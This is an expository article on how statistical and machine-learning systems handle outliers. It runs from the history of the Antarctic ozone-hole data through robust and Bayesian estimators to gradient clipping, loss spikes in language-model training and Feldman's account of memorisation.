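# Outliers in machine learning: how systems handle data they do not understand, and when it misleads them

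## What an outlier is, and the two ways to mishandle it

An outlier, or anomaly, is an observation that differs greatly from what one would expect given the other data or a system's model of the world. Some outliers are recording errors, and others are the most important observations in the data. No mathematical definition fixes how far an observation must lie from the rest, so whether it counts as an outlier always depends on what somebody expected beforehand. Machine-learning systems, which are programs that learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules, encounter outliers both in the data they learn from and in the situations they later face. They can mishandle an outlier by dismissing it when it is accurate or, at the opposite extreme, by letting it greatly distort their decisions.

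### The ozone record

Statistics teachers often use the discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole as a warning about outliers, according to *Finding the Antarctic Ozone Hole*, a page in OzDASL, a library of teaching examples. In the usual telling, NASA's Nimbus-7 satellite had been measuring ozone over the whole globe since 1978. When the ozone over Antarctica began to collapse every spring, the software rejected the low readings as impossible and deleted them, so NASA missed the hole. *Research Satellites for Atmospheric Sciences, 1978-Present*, on NASA's Earth Observatory website, gives a milder version in which the software set the readings aside and the team failed to look at them.

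The British half of the story is undisputed. Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported in *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction* (1985) that springtime ozone over Antarctica had fallen considerably, and proposed that chlorine was destroying it in the extreme cold. The Survey's Halley station had a continuous record going back to 1956. By 1984 the ozone layer above it was only about two-thirds as thick as in earlier decades, according to UKRI's *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole*. The forecasts of the time did not predict this loss. They came from models of the atmosphere at 30° north, and Farman and colleagues objected that scientists often accepted these by default as estimates for the whole planet.

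NASA's account differs from the legend. The statistician Friedrich Pukelsheim had heard the story at conferences but met no one who could document it, so he asked NASA and published its reply in the IMS Bulletin as *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (1990). Richard McPeters, head of the agency's ozone processing team, explained that the software never threw readings away. The satellite's mapping instrument took about 50 million measurements a year, and encoding and transmission errors spoiled a small fraction of them, so the software flagged any value below 180 Dobson units. (One unit corresponds to a layer of pure ozone a hundredth of a millimetre thick.) Nobody had reliably measured so little ozone before 1983.

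In the middle of 1984 the team processed the data for October 1983, and the number of flags jumped. Bhartia and McPeters, who were on the team, recount in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (2018) that they first suspected the instrument, because the satellite was well past its design life of one year, but soon ruled that out. They then checked the ground measurements from the South Pole station, which they had long trusted. These showed about 300 units, an ordinary value and nearly double what the satellite had found. The South Pole figure was wrong because someone there had taken the readings at the wrong wavelengths. Ground data did not confirm the satellite's readings until October 1984, when the station sent new data directly. In December the team submitted an abstract for a conference in Prague the following August, but Farman and colleagues published in May 1985. NASA's first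 full paper on the decline, in August 1986, showed that the October minimum had dropped by 40% in seven years.

The low readings were hard to interpret as well as hard to believe. A satellite of this kind measures ultraviolet light scattered back from the atmosphere, and software estimates the ozone that would produce it. That calculation is unstable unless it starts from an assumption about which vertical profiles of ozone are plausible. The software of 1984 used 21 standard profiles, with totals between 200 and 650 units. These profiles formed its prior, the assumptions a system starts with before it processes an observation, and none of them resembled the ozone hole. Bhartia and McPeters say that the team compensated by extrapolating from the profiles for 200 and 250 units, and that the resulting maps were fairly accurate.

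People still disagree about how much the software was to blame. In *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?*, the climate scientist Gavin Schmidt (2017) attributes the delay mainly to poor communication. Jonathan Shanklin, Farman's co-author, had written to NASA in October 1983 to ask whether satellites confirmed his low values, but his letter went to a centre that did not handle the satellite data. Farman was harsher in an oral-history interview, which a reader quotes beneath Schmidt's article. He recalled that NASA had been flagging about 70% of the October data with nobody looking at it, though even he granted that they had not deleted it. The NASA accounts come from people defending their own work, and they differ by a month on when the data were processed. Still, the team submitted an abstract five months before the British paper appeared, so it is hard to believe they had noticed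 nothing.

A less familiar episode illustrates the lesson better. Kleespies (2015), in *Discovering the ozone hole*, recalls working for the same team as a programmer in 1978, on satellite readings from 1970 and 1971. He mapped where the software had failed to produce a reasonable ozone value, and the failures for values below a floor of about 200 units clustered over Antarctica. The senior scientists discussed the map for most of an hour without resolving the matter. This account relies on his memory after 37 years, and the claim that the map already showed ozone destruction is his own interpretation.

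### Three explanations for one strange reading

A surprising observation may be a faulty measurement, a correct measurement of a rare event, or a sign that the model is wrong. A model here is whatever description of the world produced the expectation. People considered all three explanations for the ozone readings. NASA's team suspected the instrument, and Shanklin asked in his letter whether the 1982 eruption of the El Chichón volcano might be responsible. It turned out that the accepted forecasts had left out chemistry peculiar to the polar stratosphere.

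The difficulty is easier to see in a smaller case. A thermometer in a room gives five readings, in degrees Celsius, ten minutes apart:

20.1, 19.8, 20.3, 20.0, 35.0

A broken sensor, a brief fire near the thermometer, or a new heating schedule for raising tropical seedlings in the room would each produce this series.

If the sensor has broken, the room is still at about 20 degrees, and the right response is to discard the reading and replace the sensor. If there is a fire, the reading is true and somebody should act on it at once, although the forecast for next week should stay near 20. If the heating has changed, 35.0 is the only one of the five readings that describes the room now.

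Bayes' rule shows why nobody can choose between these from the numbers alone. The probability of an explanation after an observation is proportional to its prior probability multiplied by the probability of that observation if the explanation is true:

P(explanation | 35.0) ∝ P(35.0 | explanation) × P(explanation)

If a reading of 35.0 is equally likely under all three explanations, the likelihoods cancel and only the priors matter. Suppose, with invented figures, that sensors fail once in 1,000 readings, heating regimes change once in 10,000, and fires start once in 100,000. The probabilities are then about 90% for the sensor, 9% for the heating and just under 1% for the fire. Someone with a new sensor and old wiring would reach quite different figures from the same data. Even at 1%, the fire may be the explanation to act on, because walking down the corridor to look takes so little effort.

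Choosing between the explanations requires evidence that is likely under one explanation and unlikely under another. A sixth reading of 20.1 would count heavily against the new heating. A sixth reading of 35.2 would count against a momentary glitch, but a sensor stuck at a high value would also produce it, and it takes a second thermometer to tell a stuck sensor from a hot room. The second instrument can also be the faulty one, as at the South Pole station. Shanklin told UKRI that spot measurements alone cannot distinguish a one-off event from a systematic change, and that the unbroken Halley series gave his team an advantage. The NASA team could compare locations. Gavin Schmidt notes that the satellite's values looked normal everywhere outside the polar vortex, the ring of winds that encloses the Antarctic air in winter. A failing instrument would not easily explain that pattern.

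### Ignoring and derailment

An informative outlier reflects something true that should change the decision. Ignoring means that an informative outlier has little or no effect on a system's conclusions or actions, as when the building's software drops the 35.0 reading as a glitch during a real fire. Derailment means that one or a few outliers lead a system to make far worse decisions than it would have made without them. For example, a controller might mistake a glitch for the room's new temperature and switch off the heating for a week in January. A true reading could do the same harm if the controller treated the heat from a two-minute fire as the room's new normal temperature.

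Guarding against one failure tends to make the other more likely, because a glitch and a fire look the same when the fifth reading arrives. A rule based only on a reading's distance from the rest must treat both the same way, so any adjustment that reduces the effect of glitches reduces the effect of fires equally. Even the choice of an ordinary summary affects how much the fifth reading counts, since the mean of the five readings rises to 23.04 while the median stays at 20.1.

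The ozone team faced the same problem on a much larger scale. If one in 10,000 of their 50 million yearly measurements had been corrupt (again an invented rate), a map that accepted everything would have included 5,000 false values a year, some of which would have looked like holes. A filter that deleted every value under 180 units would have produced clean maps with no hole in them. Flagging keeps the reading, marks it as doubtful and leaves a person to judge it later. Alarms for unfamiliar input in machine learning work in much the same way. Checking flagged readings takes time and attention, and in 1984 the processing was already running about nine months behind the satellite.

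More information can reduce both kinds of error at once. With a second thermometer, a system can reject more glitches and also catch more fires, while a stricter threshold only exchanges one kind of error for the other. Without more information, somebody has to decide which mistake is worse. Makers of smoke alarms accept many false alarms from burnt toast to avoid missing a real fire. An engineer whose system can shut down a power station based on a single reading may want the opposite balance.

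### How a learning system forms its expectations

In machine learning, a model is a mathematical function that turns an input into an output: a photograph into the word "cat", say, or the last four temperatures into a prediction of the next. Its behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. The crudest model of the room has one parameter, a temperature that it predicts every time. A neural network, which is a model built from layers of simple arithmetic units, may have billions, and engineers usually call most of them weights. The loss is a number that measures how far the model's output lies from the right answer. Training is the process of adjusting the parameters until the average loss over a set of examples is small. In symbols, training looks for the parameters θ that minimise

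(1/n) Σ L(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where f_θ is the model, xᵢ and yᵢ are the i-th input and its correct output, L is the loss and n is the number of examples.

That formula covers only the examples. The examples come from a population of situations called the training distribution, and an input of a kind that is rare or absent in that population is called an out-of-distribution input. A low average loss is good evidence of how the model will do on inputs like the examples, but weak evidence of how it will do on other kinds. The ozone forecasts were not trained in this sense, but they had a similar weakness, because calculations for 30° north were a poor guide to the Pole.

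A trained model also has a prior, though usually nobody has written it down. Anyone could have listed the 21 profiles in NASA's software and seen that they stopped at 200 units, but a neural network's prior is spread across its weights, and there is no list to check.

A language model is a neural network that learns from a large body of text to predict the next piece of text from what came before. Its context is the text it can use at a given moment, including the user's request, any documents supplied and the model's own earlier words. A language-model agent is a language model that works in a loop. It takes an action with a tool, such as running a program or searching the web, and chooses its next action after the result is added to its context. The agent's expectations come from both its weights, which store what it learned in training, and its context, so a surprising result can conflict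 with either.

### Where an outlier enters

Outliers in the training data affect the parameters, and through them every later output. If the 35.0 was a glitch and was used to train a model of the room, the model may forecast temperatures that are slightly too high. An outlier can also be an input to a trained model. It then leaves the parameters unchanged and directly affects only one output, although that output could keep a car from braking.

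The remaining route is a stream of observations, which a system uses to revise its beliefs as it goes. The effect of an odd reading depends on what came before it and can last long afterward. A stream can make an outlier easier to understand. Ozone values under 180 units meant a great deal when they suddenly became more common in one region and one season, though a single such value meant very little. A stream can also prolong a mistake. An agent that misreads an error message may write the misreading into its context, where it becomes part of the input to every later step.

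## How far one strange data point moves an estimate

Because training minimises the average loss, the choice of loss function decides in advance how much a single strange example will count. The effect is easiest to follow in the one-parameter model of the room, which predicts the same temperature m every time. Its error on a reading x is the residual, r = x − m. Each reading pulls m towards itself with a force equal to the slope of the loss at that residual. Statisticians write this pull as ψ(r), and the best m lies where the pulls cancel:

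Σ ψ(xᵢ − m) = 0

### The pull of a distant reading

The most common loss is squared error, L(r) = r²/2. Its slope is r, so a reading twice as far from the estimate pulls on it twice as hard, without limit. The pulls cancel when the estimate is the mean, which for the five readings is 23.04, more than two and a half degrees from any of them.

Absolute error, L(r) = |r|, has a slope of +1 for every reading above the estimate m and −1 for every reading below it. A reading of 35.0 therefore pulls the estimate no harder than 20.3 does, and the pulls cancel when m is the median, 20.1.

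The Huber loss, which the statistician Peter Huber proposed in 1964, combines squared and absolute error. For a point that differs from the estimate by r, the loss is r²/2 up to a chosen distance δ and δ(|r| − δ/2) beyond it. A point's pull on the estimate therefore grows with its distance up to δ and then stays constant. With δ set at one degree, the estimate is 20.30.

Redescending estimators limit the effect of outliers further, because a reading's pull on the estimate rises with distance at first and then falls back to zero. In Tukey's biweight, a well-known version, a reading at distance r from the estimate has a pull of ψ(r) = r(1 − r²/k²)² out to distance k, and zero beyond it. With k at five degrees, the pull is strongest about 2.2 degrees out, and the 35.0 reading has none. The estimate is 20.05, the mean of the other four readings.

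| Loss | Estimate from the five readings | Estimate if the last reading were 350.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error (mean) | 23.04 | 86.04 |
| Absolute error (median) | 20.10 | 20.10 |
| Huber, δ = 1 | 20.30 | 20.30 |
| Biweight, k = 5 | 20.05 | 20.05 |

The estimates in the lower three rows are better only if the room is still at about 20 degrees. If the new heating has come on and the room really is at 35, the mean is off by 12 degrees and the biweight estimate by almost 15.

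Another weakness of redescending estimators is that the pulls can cancel at more than one value of m. At m = 35.0 the last reading has a residual of zero and the other four are too far away to pull, so 35.0 also solves the equation. A search that started from the last reading would stop there and discard the four good ones.

Limits on pull are also common in the training of neural networks, where gradient clipping caps the size of a single training step.

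### Influence and breakdown point

The influence function measures how far an estimate moves when a tiny share of the data sits at one chosen value. If T(F) is the estimate computed from a distribution F, and Δₓ is a distribution with all its weight at x, the influence of x is

IF(x) = lim (ε → 0) [ T((1 − ε)F + εΔₓ) − T(F) ] / ε

The influence function of the mean is x minus the mean, which has no upper limit. For the median, the Huber estimate and the biweight, the influence function has the same shape as ψ, so it is bounded. The same contrast appears in a small sample. Adding a reading x to n others moves their mean by (x − mean)/(n + 1). The 35.0 reading moves the mean of the first four by 14.95/5, or 2.99 degrees, but moves their median by only 0.05 degrees.

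The breakdown point is the smallest share of bad data that can push an estimate arbitrarily far from the truth. For the mean, one bad reading is enough however many good ones there are, so its breakdown point is 0. The median's breakdown point is one half. Moving the median of five readings to any chosen value would require corrupting three of them. No sensible estimator can do better than one half, because beyond that the bad data are the majority and there is no way to tell from the numbers alone which group is right.

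A high breakdown point also makes an estimate slow to follow a real change. Suppose the new heating has come on and a controller uses the median of the latest five readings. The median stays near 20 through the first two warm readings and jumps to 35 at the third, twenty minutes after the first. A median of the latest 101 readings would take more than eight hours to make the same jump.

Influence describes the effect of a vanishingly small amount of contamination, but real datasets often contain more. *Generalised Robust Bayes for Joint Inference of Model and Contamination* (2026) assumes that a fixed share of the data comes from an arbitrary other source. It weights each observation by a power of the probability density the model assigns it. Outliers far out in the model's tails therefore contribute very little, but bad data close to the good data keep much more of their weight.

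### Leverage and masking

All the estimators above assess a reading by its residual. This works badly when an outlier has unusual inputs, because such a point can pull the fitted model so close to itself that its residual is small.

Suppose a room's temperature rises by one degree for each step on the heater's dial, with 18, 19, 20 and 21 degrees at settings 1 to 4. Somebody then observes 19 degrees at setting 2 but types the setting as 20. A least-squares line through the first four points has a slope of 1. With the mistyped point included, the slope is about −0.01, so the dial appears to have almost no effect. The mistyped point is only 0.29 degrees from the new line, closer than any of the four correct ones, while the correct point at setting 4 is 1.58 degrees away. An engineer who looked for large residuals would therefore suspect a correct observation instead of the mistyped one.

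A point's leverage measures how strongly the fitted line follows it. For a line with one input it is

h = 1/n + (x − x̄)² / Σ(xⱼ − x̄)²

where x̄ is the average input. For the mistyped point, h is 0.98. If its recorded temperature rose by one degree, the line at that setting would rise by 0.98 degrees.

Absolute error does not help here. A flat line at 19 degrees has a total absolute error of 4, while the correct line has 18, all from the mistyped point. Huber's loss has the same weakness.

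Assuming in the model that large errors sometimes happen does not reliably help either. *Bayesian Analysis on Limiting the Student-t Linear Regression Model* (Hayashi, 2020) examined regression with errors from a heavy-tailed Student-t distribution, under which extreme values are rare but not practically impossible. The study generated ordinary points with inputs between −2 and 2 and moved one outlier across inputs from −50 to 50. The model resisted the outlier only while its input stayed within a limited range around the other points. Outside that range, the outlier pulled the fitted line close to itself, which left no large error for the model to discount. *On Asymptotic Outlier Rejection in Bayesian Mixed Poisson Regression Models* (2026) proves a similar failure for models of counts. As an outlier's input goes to infinity, the conclusions do not converge to those that the good data alone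 would support.

An outlier can also escape detection by inflating the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. A popular rule flags any reading more than two standard deviations from the mean. Among the five readings the standard deviation is 6.7 degrees, almost all of it due to the 35.0, which therefore lies only 1.79 standard deviations from the mean. The rule can never flag a reading in a sample of five, however extreme, because none can lie more than 4/√5, or about 1.79, standard deviations from the mean.

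With ten readings, a single extreme one can be up to 2.85 standard deviations from the mean, and the rule can catch it. Two equally extreme readings can each be only 1.90 away, so the rule misses both. This is called masking, where several outliers keep one another from being detected. A robust measure of spread avoids it in these cases. The median distance of the five readings from their median is 0.2 degrees, and the 35.0 reading is about 75 times that far from the median.

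One outlier can also make good data look bad. In *Rejection of Outliers*, Frank Anscombe (1960) considered a rule that rejects every reading whose distance from the mean exceeds a fixed limit. If the thermometer's normal error is 0.2 degrees and the limit is three times that, the rule rejects all five readings, because the 35.0 shifts the mean so far that every reading is at least 2.7 degrees from it. Anscombe preferred to reject only the most distant reading, recompute the mean, and repeat the test. On the room's data, that procedure removes only the 35.0.

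### When a prior and an observation conflict

A Bayesian calculation applies the same rule to outliers as to any other data. How much a strange observation changes the updated belief, called the posterior, depends on the shapes of the distributions used in the calculation, especially their tails.

If a quantity θ has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1, and an instrument whose errors are normal with variance 1 shows 10, the posterior is normal with mean 5 and variance 0.5. Hayashi gives the same calculation for an observation of 15, where the posterior mean is 7.5 and the variance is still 0.5.

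This conclusion is strange because 5 was very improbable under both the prior and the instrument reading, yet the posterior is centred there and is narrower than either. Both 0 and 10 lie about seven posterior standard deviations away. Before the measurement, the model gave a reading at least 10 away from 0 a probability of under two in a trillion, which strongly suggests that some assumption is wrong. The posterior variance does not reflect this, since it would also be 0.5 if the instrument had shown 0.

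The compromise results from the thin tails of the normal distribution, where the density of an error r falls off as exp(−r²/2). Two errors of 5, one in the prior and one in the instrument, are therefore far more probable than a single error of 10, so the estimate lands midway between the prior mean and the reading. A Student-t distribution has heavier tails, especially when it has few degrees of freedom. With 4 degrees of freedom and scale 1, its density falls off as (1 + r²/4)^(−5/2). If both distributions have this shape, an error of 10 in one source alone is almost six times as probable as an error of 5 in each.

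Now give the instrument those Student-t errors and keep the normal prior. The most probable θ solves

θ = 5(10 − θ) / (4 + (10 − θ)²)

and is about 0.5. The observation has hardly mattered. With a Student-t prior and normal errors, the answer is the mirror image, about 9.5, and it is the prior that has hardly mattered. In a conflict, the source with the heavier tail gives way, because its distribution allows for its being far off.

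The right-hand side of that equation is a redescending pull. Assuming a distribution for the errors also fixes the loss, because the loss is the negative logarithm of the density. Normal errors give squared error, and Student-t errors give a loss whose pull fades for distant readings. With the normal prior and Student-t instrument, the most probable θ is 1 for a reading of 2, about 1.24 for a reading of 3, 1 again for a reading of 5, and 0.05 for a reading of 100. Past a certain point, a more extreme reading changes the estimate less, even when the reading is true.

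If both the prior and the errors follow the Student-t distribution, the posterior has two equal peaks, at about 0.4 and 9.6, with a valley between them. This shape accurately represents the conflict between the prior and the data point, but a program that reports only the posterior mean will still return 5.

The statistician Bruno de Finetti had argued by 1961 that Bayesian reasoning could handle outliers in this way, without a separate rule for rejecting them. Philip Dawid worked out conditions for this in 1973 for a single unknown location, and Anthony O'Hagan took the problem further in 1979. O'Hagan and Pericchi (2012), in *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution*, reviewed fifty years of such results. They found that models built on normal distributions typically produce a compromise between conflicting sources, while heavy-tailed models give more weight to one source and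 wholly or partly reject the other as the conflict grows. They also warned that the theorems were far from covering models as complex as those in routine use.

Whether a model rejects an outlier partly or completely matters when the size of the ordinary errors is unknown. *Simple proof of robustness for Bayesian heavy-tailed linear regression models* (Gagnon, 2025) shows that under Student-t errors, each outlier still favours a larger estimate of the noise, however far away it moves. Only still heavier tails, which shrink at a rate close to 1/r, remove the outlier's influence completely.

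Later work has found other settings where heavy tails protect less against outliers than people expect. *Outlier-Robust Bayesian Multivariate Analysis with Correlation-Intact Sandwich Mixture* (2025) reports that the usual heavy-tailed models fail to reject outliers fully when each observation has several correlated components. *Doubly Outlier-Robust Online Infinite Hidden Markov Model* (2026) deals with models of data streams that switch between regimes and can add a new regime at any time. In these models, a Student-t distribution for the next reading does not limit the damage from a large outlier, which the model assigns with great confidence to a new or little-used regime. In the room example, the model would mistake a glitch for a new heating schedule. Even the definitions for measuring such effects are recent. *A theoretical framework for M-posteriors* (2025) proposes an influence function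 and a breakdown point for a whole posterior distribution.

### The price of robustness

Anscombe compared a rule for rejecting outliers to fire insurance. The premium is the extra error the rule causes when all the data are good, and the protection is the error it prevents when some are bad. For large samples of normally distributed data, the median's variance is about 57% higher than the mean's, which is a high premium. The variance of the Huber estimate with δ at 1.345 standard deviations is only about 5% higher than the mean's.

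*Robust high-dimensional Bayesian regression with non-Gaussian errors under global--local shrinkage priors* (2026) reports a simulation in which a single entry in the data moved outwards by up to 30 standard deviations. The error of the model with normal noise rose from 0.38 to 0.66, while the error of the heavy-tailed model stayed near 0.47, so the heavy-tailed model was worse on clean data but better once the outlier was large.

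This accounting treats every outlier as a fault and leaves out the harm of ignoring a true one. The normal model can also suppress a true outlier if the prior is strong. *Limiting the Shrinkage for the Exceptional by Objective Robust Bayesian Analysis* (Pericchi and Perez, 2026) revisits a famous dataset of 18 baseball players from 1970, in which each player's first 45 attempts are used to predict his batting average, roughly his share of successful attempts, for the rest of the season. The standard method uses the group as a normal prior and pulls every player's estimate towards the group average of 0.265 by the same proportion. Roberto Clemente began at 0.400. The method predicted 0.290 for the rest of his season, but he batted 0.346.

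A heavy-tailed prior pulls the estimates for exceptional players less strongly towards the average. With one such prior, the adjustment stops growing beyond a certain distance from the average. With another, the Cauchy, it shrinks towards zero. Pericchi and Perez report that sensible versions of both improved the estimate for Clemente and reduced the total squared error compared with the standard method. But the other fast starters were mostly lucky. Frank Robinson's average fell from 0.378 to 0.298, and Jay Johnstone's from 0.333 to 0.222. Nobody could have distinguished Clemente from them using the first 45 attempts alone, though his earlier seasons would have helped.

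Choosing the tails therefore means judging which source to trust, and people rarely have good grounds for that judgement. Fúquene, Cook and Pericchi, writing about clinical trials, point out that researchers may know a good deal beforehand about the centre and spread of a distribution but very little about its tails, which determine the result when the prior and the data conflict. They recommend heavy-tailed priors, so that the estimate follows the new data in such a conflict. This suits a trial with many carefully recorded patients better than a single reading from a cheap sensor.

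### Evidence that can break the tie

Anscombe noted that if two readings disagree and nothing else is known, an impartial rule must reject both or toss a coin. An observer who finds one reading more reasonable is already using prior knowledge. Robust methods do not solve this problem, since they limit how far a strange data point can derail an estimate only by accepting that some data will be ignored.

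The simplest remedy is to repeat the measurement, which Anscombe preferred to rejecting the outlier wherever possible. This works well with heavy-tailed models because readings that agree strengthen the evidence for the same value. The readings must be independent, so a second one from a stuck thermometer would not count. In the example with two equal peaks, a second independent reading of 10 makes the peak near 10 more than 2,000 times as high as the one near 0.

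A model can also include the possibility that a reading is faulty. Verdinelli and Wasserman (1991) analysed models in which each observation has some probability of being an outlier, and showed that this probability can itself be treated as unknown. In the earlier example with a normal prior and normal errors, suppose that 1% of readings are instead faulty and equally likely to show any value between −50 and 50. A reading of 10 is then almost certainly a fault, and the posterior goes back to the prior, with mean 0 and variance 1. This is much more sensible than a confident estimate of 5, and the calculation also gives the probability that the reading is faulty, which an operator can act on.

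The fault model can still mislead if its list of possible explanations is incomplete. If θ itself also has a 1% chance of having jumped to any value in the same range, a fault and a jump are equally probable explanations of the 10. A second sensor can distinguish them. If it also shows 10, the odds favour a jump by about 2,800 to 1, provided that the two sensors fail independently, which they might not if they share a power supply. Object trackers have to make the same choice many times a second, and commonly use a gate, which discards any measurement too far from the predicted position.

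## Rare and strange examples in the training data

Fitting one temperature to five readings takes a single calculation. A neural network reaches its parameters through thousands or millions of small steps, and a strange example can count for almost nothing at one stage of that process and a great deal at another. The usual procedure is gradient descent. The gradient g lists the slope of the loss with respect to every parameter, and each step moves the parameters a short way downhill:

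θ ← θ − ηg

The learning rate η controls the length of the step. Engineers rarely compute the gradient g from the whole dataset. Instead, at each step they average the gradients of a batch of examples.

### How a network comes to memorise an oddity

Suppose a classifier is trained to tell cats from dogs on 1,000 photographs, one of which shows a hairless cat. The usual loss for an example is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct label, and the example pulls on the model's score with a strength of 1 − p. At the start, p is about 0.5 for every photograph, so each pull has a strength of about 0.5. The 999 ordinary photographs mostly pull in shared directions, and the network learns to use fur, ears and muzzles. The hairless cat supplies only a thousandth of the total pull, so it has little effect. Its loss may even rise for a while if it has more in common with the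 dogs.

Later in training, the ordinary photographs reach p = 0.999. Each now pulls with a strength of 0.001, or about 1 in total. If the hairless cat is still at p = 0.01, it pulls with a strength of 0.99, which is about half of the remaining pull.

A small model cannot fit that photograph without getting some ordinary ones wrong. When it starts to, the loss on the ordinary photographs rises and training corrects those errors, so the cat stays misclassified. A large network has enough spare parameters to change its output for this one photograph while barely changing it for the others. Researchers call this memorisation, meaning that the model gets the example right only because it was in the training data. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, notes that deep networks typically get 95–100% of their training examples right even where they get only 50–80% of new ones right.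 They can also fit over 90% of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, when its labels are assigned at random.

The same network can therefore ignore the hairless cat if training stops early and memorise it if training goes on.

### Clipping the gradient

Gradient clipping limits what one batch can do in one step. If the length, or norm, of the gradient exceeds a limit c, the training program shrinks it to c and keeps its direction:

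g ← g · c/‖g‖ whenever ‖g‖ > c

Gradient clipping with a limit of 1 scales a gradient of norm 50 by 1/50. This bounds influence much as the Huber loss does, but it scales the gradient of the whole batch. If one document caused nearly all of that norm and the rest of the batch contributed a useful gradient of norm 0.3, the useful part shrinks to 0.006, and the step still points almost exactly in the odd document's direction. The limit also applies to each step separately, so a model can still memorise an example in many small steps if it appears on every pass through the data.

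In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) report a median gradient norm of 0.13 for a language model with 1.6 billion parameters. After the warm-up period, the norm exceeded the clipping limit of 1 on only 0.16% of steps, and they suspect that anomalous batches, such as very repetitive ones, were the cause. Their program also skipped five steps whenever the norm exceeded 5, which happened twice in almost 81,000 steps. *CAST* (2026), which compares several clipping methods, reports a much larger norm of 918.79 in one run.

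A huge gradient can have causes other than strange data. In an earlier attempt by Donaghy and colleagues, the gradient norm in the first part of the network passed 1,000 because of how the program rounded the weights to 8-bit numbers.

### Loss spikes

Engineers use clipping mainly to try to contain loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in the training loss. Some spikes last a few steps and do no harm, but others ruin the model. *ZClip* (2025) notes that PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, had more than 20 spikes during training. Each time, the team went back to a saved copy of the model and skipped several hundred batches.

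Clipping has not eliminated loss spikes. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes the training of a family of open language models, the largest with 375 billion parameters. It counts a spike when the loss rises more than five standard deviations above its recent median, with the standard deviation estimated robustly. In the largest run, clipping at a norm of 1 was active on 1.5% of steps in the first phase and 0.5% in the second. The training that produced the final model still had 154 spikes, and another 222 occurred in stretches of training that the team abandoned. The team returned 40 times to a saved copy older than the latest one.

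In one of these episodes, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18 near step 199,555. The team restarted from a copy saved some 50 steps earlier, and in five of the six attempts that got far enough, the loss spiked again at almost the same point. When they went back about 3,500 steps instead, training passed that point without a spike, but more spikes followed a few hundred steps later. If the restarts used the same text in the same order, as the repetition suggests, that text caused a spike only when the network was in a particular state.

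*Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a report on the Ling language models, similarly attributes spikes to specific interactions between the data and the optimiser, the procedure that turns gradients into steps. When a spike occurs, the Ling team's program skips the update and puts the same examples back into later batches at random. This avoids the bad step without losing the data, so it is much better than deleting the examples.

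Other studies attribute loss spikes mainly to the optimiser and the network. Adam, the most widely used optimiser, divides each parameter's step by a running average of the recent size of its gradients. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) found that this average fell before every spike in a small language model. The smaller divisor makes the steps too long, so an ordinary batch might start a spike. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) found spikes under several random orderings of the data but none in networks with fewer than ten layers. In *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026), skipping the batch that set off a spike and restoring the optimiser's earlier state only delayed the next spike. A small change to the network's normalisation layers greatly reduced the spikes.

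Together, these results make it unlikely that most spikes come from a few bad documents that somebody could find and delete. A long enough run of bad data can still do great harm. *Reactive Optimizers* (2026) inserted four stretches of random images with random labels into the training of an image classifier. The first two lowered test accuracy by 50 and 66 percentage points under OPAL, an optimiser that can revise its own rules during a run, and by about as much under ordinary optimisers. OPAL introduced clipping and then added a gate that holds back any batch whose loss is far above that of recent clean batches. Such a gate would also hold back a batch of accurate data about something new.

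### Outliers that pull in opposite directions

Genuine examples can destabilise training too. In *Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural Network Optimization*, Rosenfeld and Risteski (2023) trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and recorded the loss on every training image. The images whose loss changed most from one step to the next often fell into pairs of groups that shared a conspicuous feature but had different labels, such as planes against a blue sky and other things against a blue sky.

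A simplified calculation shows why such pairs matter. Let w be the weight that the network gives to blue sky as evidence for "plane". Near the point of balance, suppose the loss on the planes is (a/2)(w − 1)² and the loss on the other sky images is (a/2)(w + 1)². At w = 0 the two groups pull with strengths of −a and +a. These cancel, so the average gradient is zero however strong the two pulls are. If the groups are equally large and make up the whole dataset, a step of gradient descent gives

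w ← (1 − ηa)w

With η = 0.1 and a = 19, a small deviation changes sign and shrinks by 10% at every step. With a = 21, it changes sign and grows by 10% at every step. Deviations grow when a exceeds 2/η, which is 20 here.

Training tends to push a upwards, because the network amplifies features that help it predict, and blue sky helps until the network finds something better. Past the tipping point, the loss on planes and the loss on other sky images rise alternately. Both groups are a small part of the real dataset, so the average loss barely changes at first. Eventually the swings grow large enough to make the overall loss spike, after which the network either relies less on the sky or ends up with very different parameters. When Rosenfeld and Risteski fed a plain block of sky colour through a network during training, its class probabilities swung back and forth in this way.

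They do not claim to have a complete explanation. They sorted the groups by eye, gave no formal definition of an opposing outlier, and mostly used the whole dataset at each step, although the same pattern appeared less regularly with batches. An image could also be an outlier for one network and not another, depending on how strongly each network's internal features respond to it. The 2025 study of Adam found that spikes began when a related measure of curvature crossed the same threshold, 2/η. This supports the account of the instability, but the study did not test whether opposing groups caused it.

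### Why memorising rare examples can help

The birds against a blue sky and the hairless cat are correct data. Feldman argues that a learner often has to memorise examples like these to be accurate, even though it will also memorise some errors.

In "Does Learning Require Memorization?", Vitaly Feldman treats each class as a mixture of many subgroups, a few common and most of them rare, and assumes that a learner cannot do well on a subgroup until it has seen a member. In a dataset of n examples, many subgroups appear exactly once. Some of these have a true frequency of around 1/n, so more of their members will turn up later, and memorising the single example improves accuracy on them. Others are so rare that memorising the example gains almost nothing. The learner cannot tell from one example which kind of subgroup it came from, so if it avoids memorising single examples, it loses accuracy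 on the subgroups that will appear again.

Feldman defines how far a training procedure A memorises example i of a dataset S as

mem(A, S, i) = P[correct on i after training on S] − P[correct on i after training on S without i]

His main theorem gives the price of not fitting the examples that appear once:

expected error ≥ lowest possible error + τ₁ × (expected number of single examples not fitted)

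The factor τ₁ depends on how common the subgroups are. Feldman calculates it for 50,000 examples from 50,000 subgroups whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, so the i-th most common subgroup has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples are then the only one from their subgroup, and each one the learner doesn't fit adds at least 0.47/n to its error. A learner that fits none of them has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best possible.

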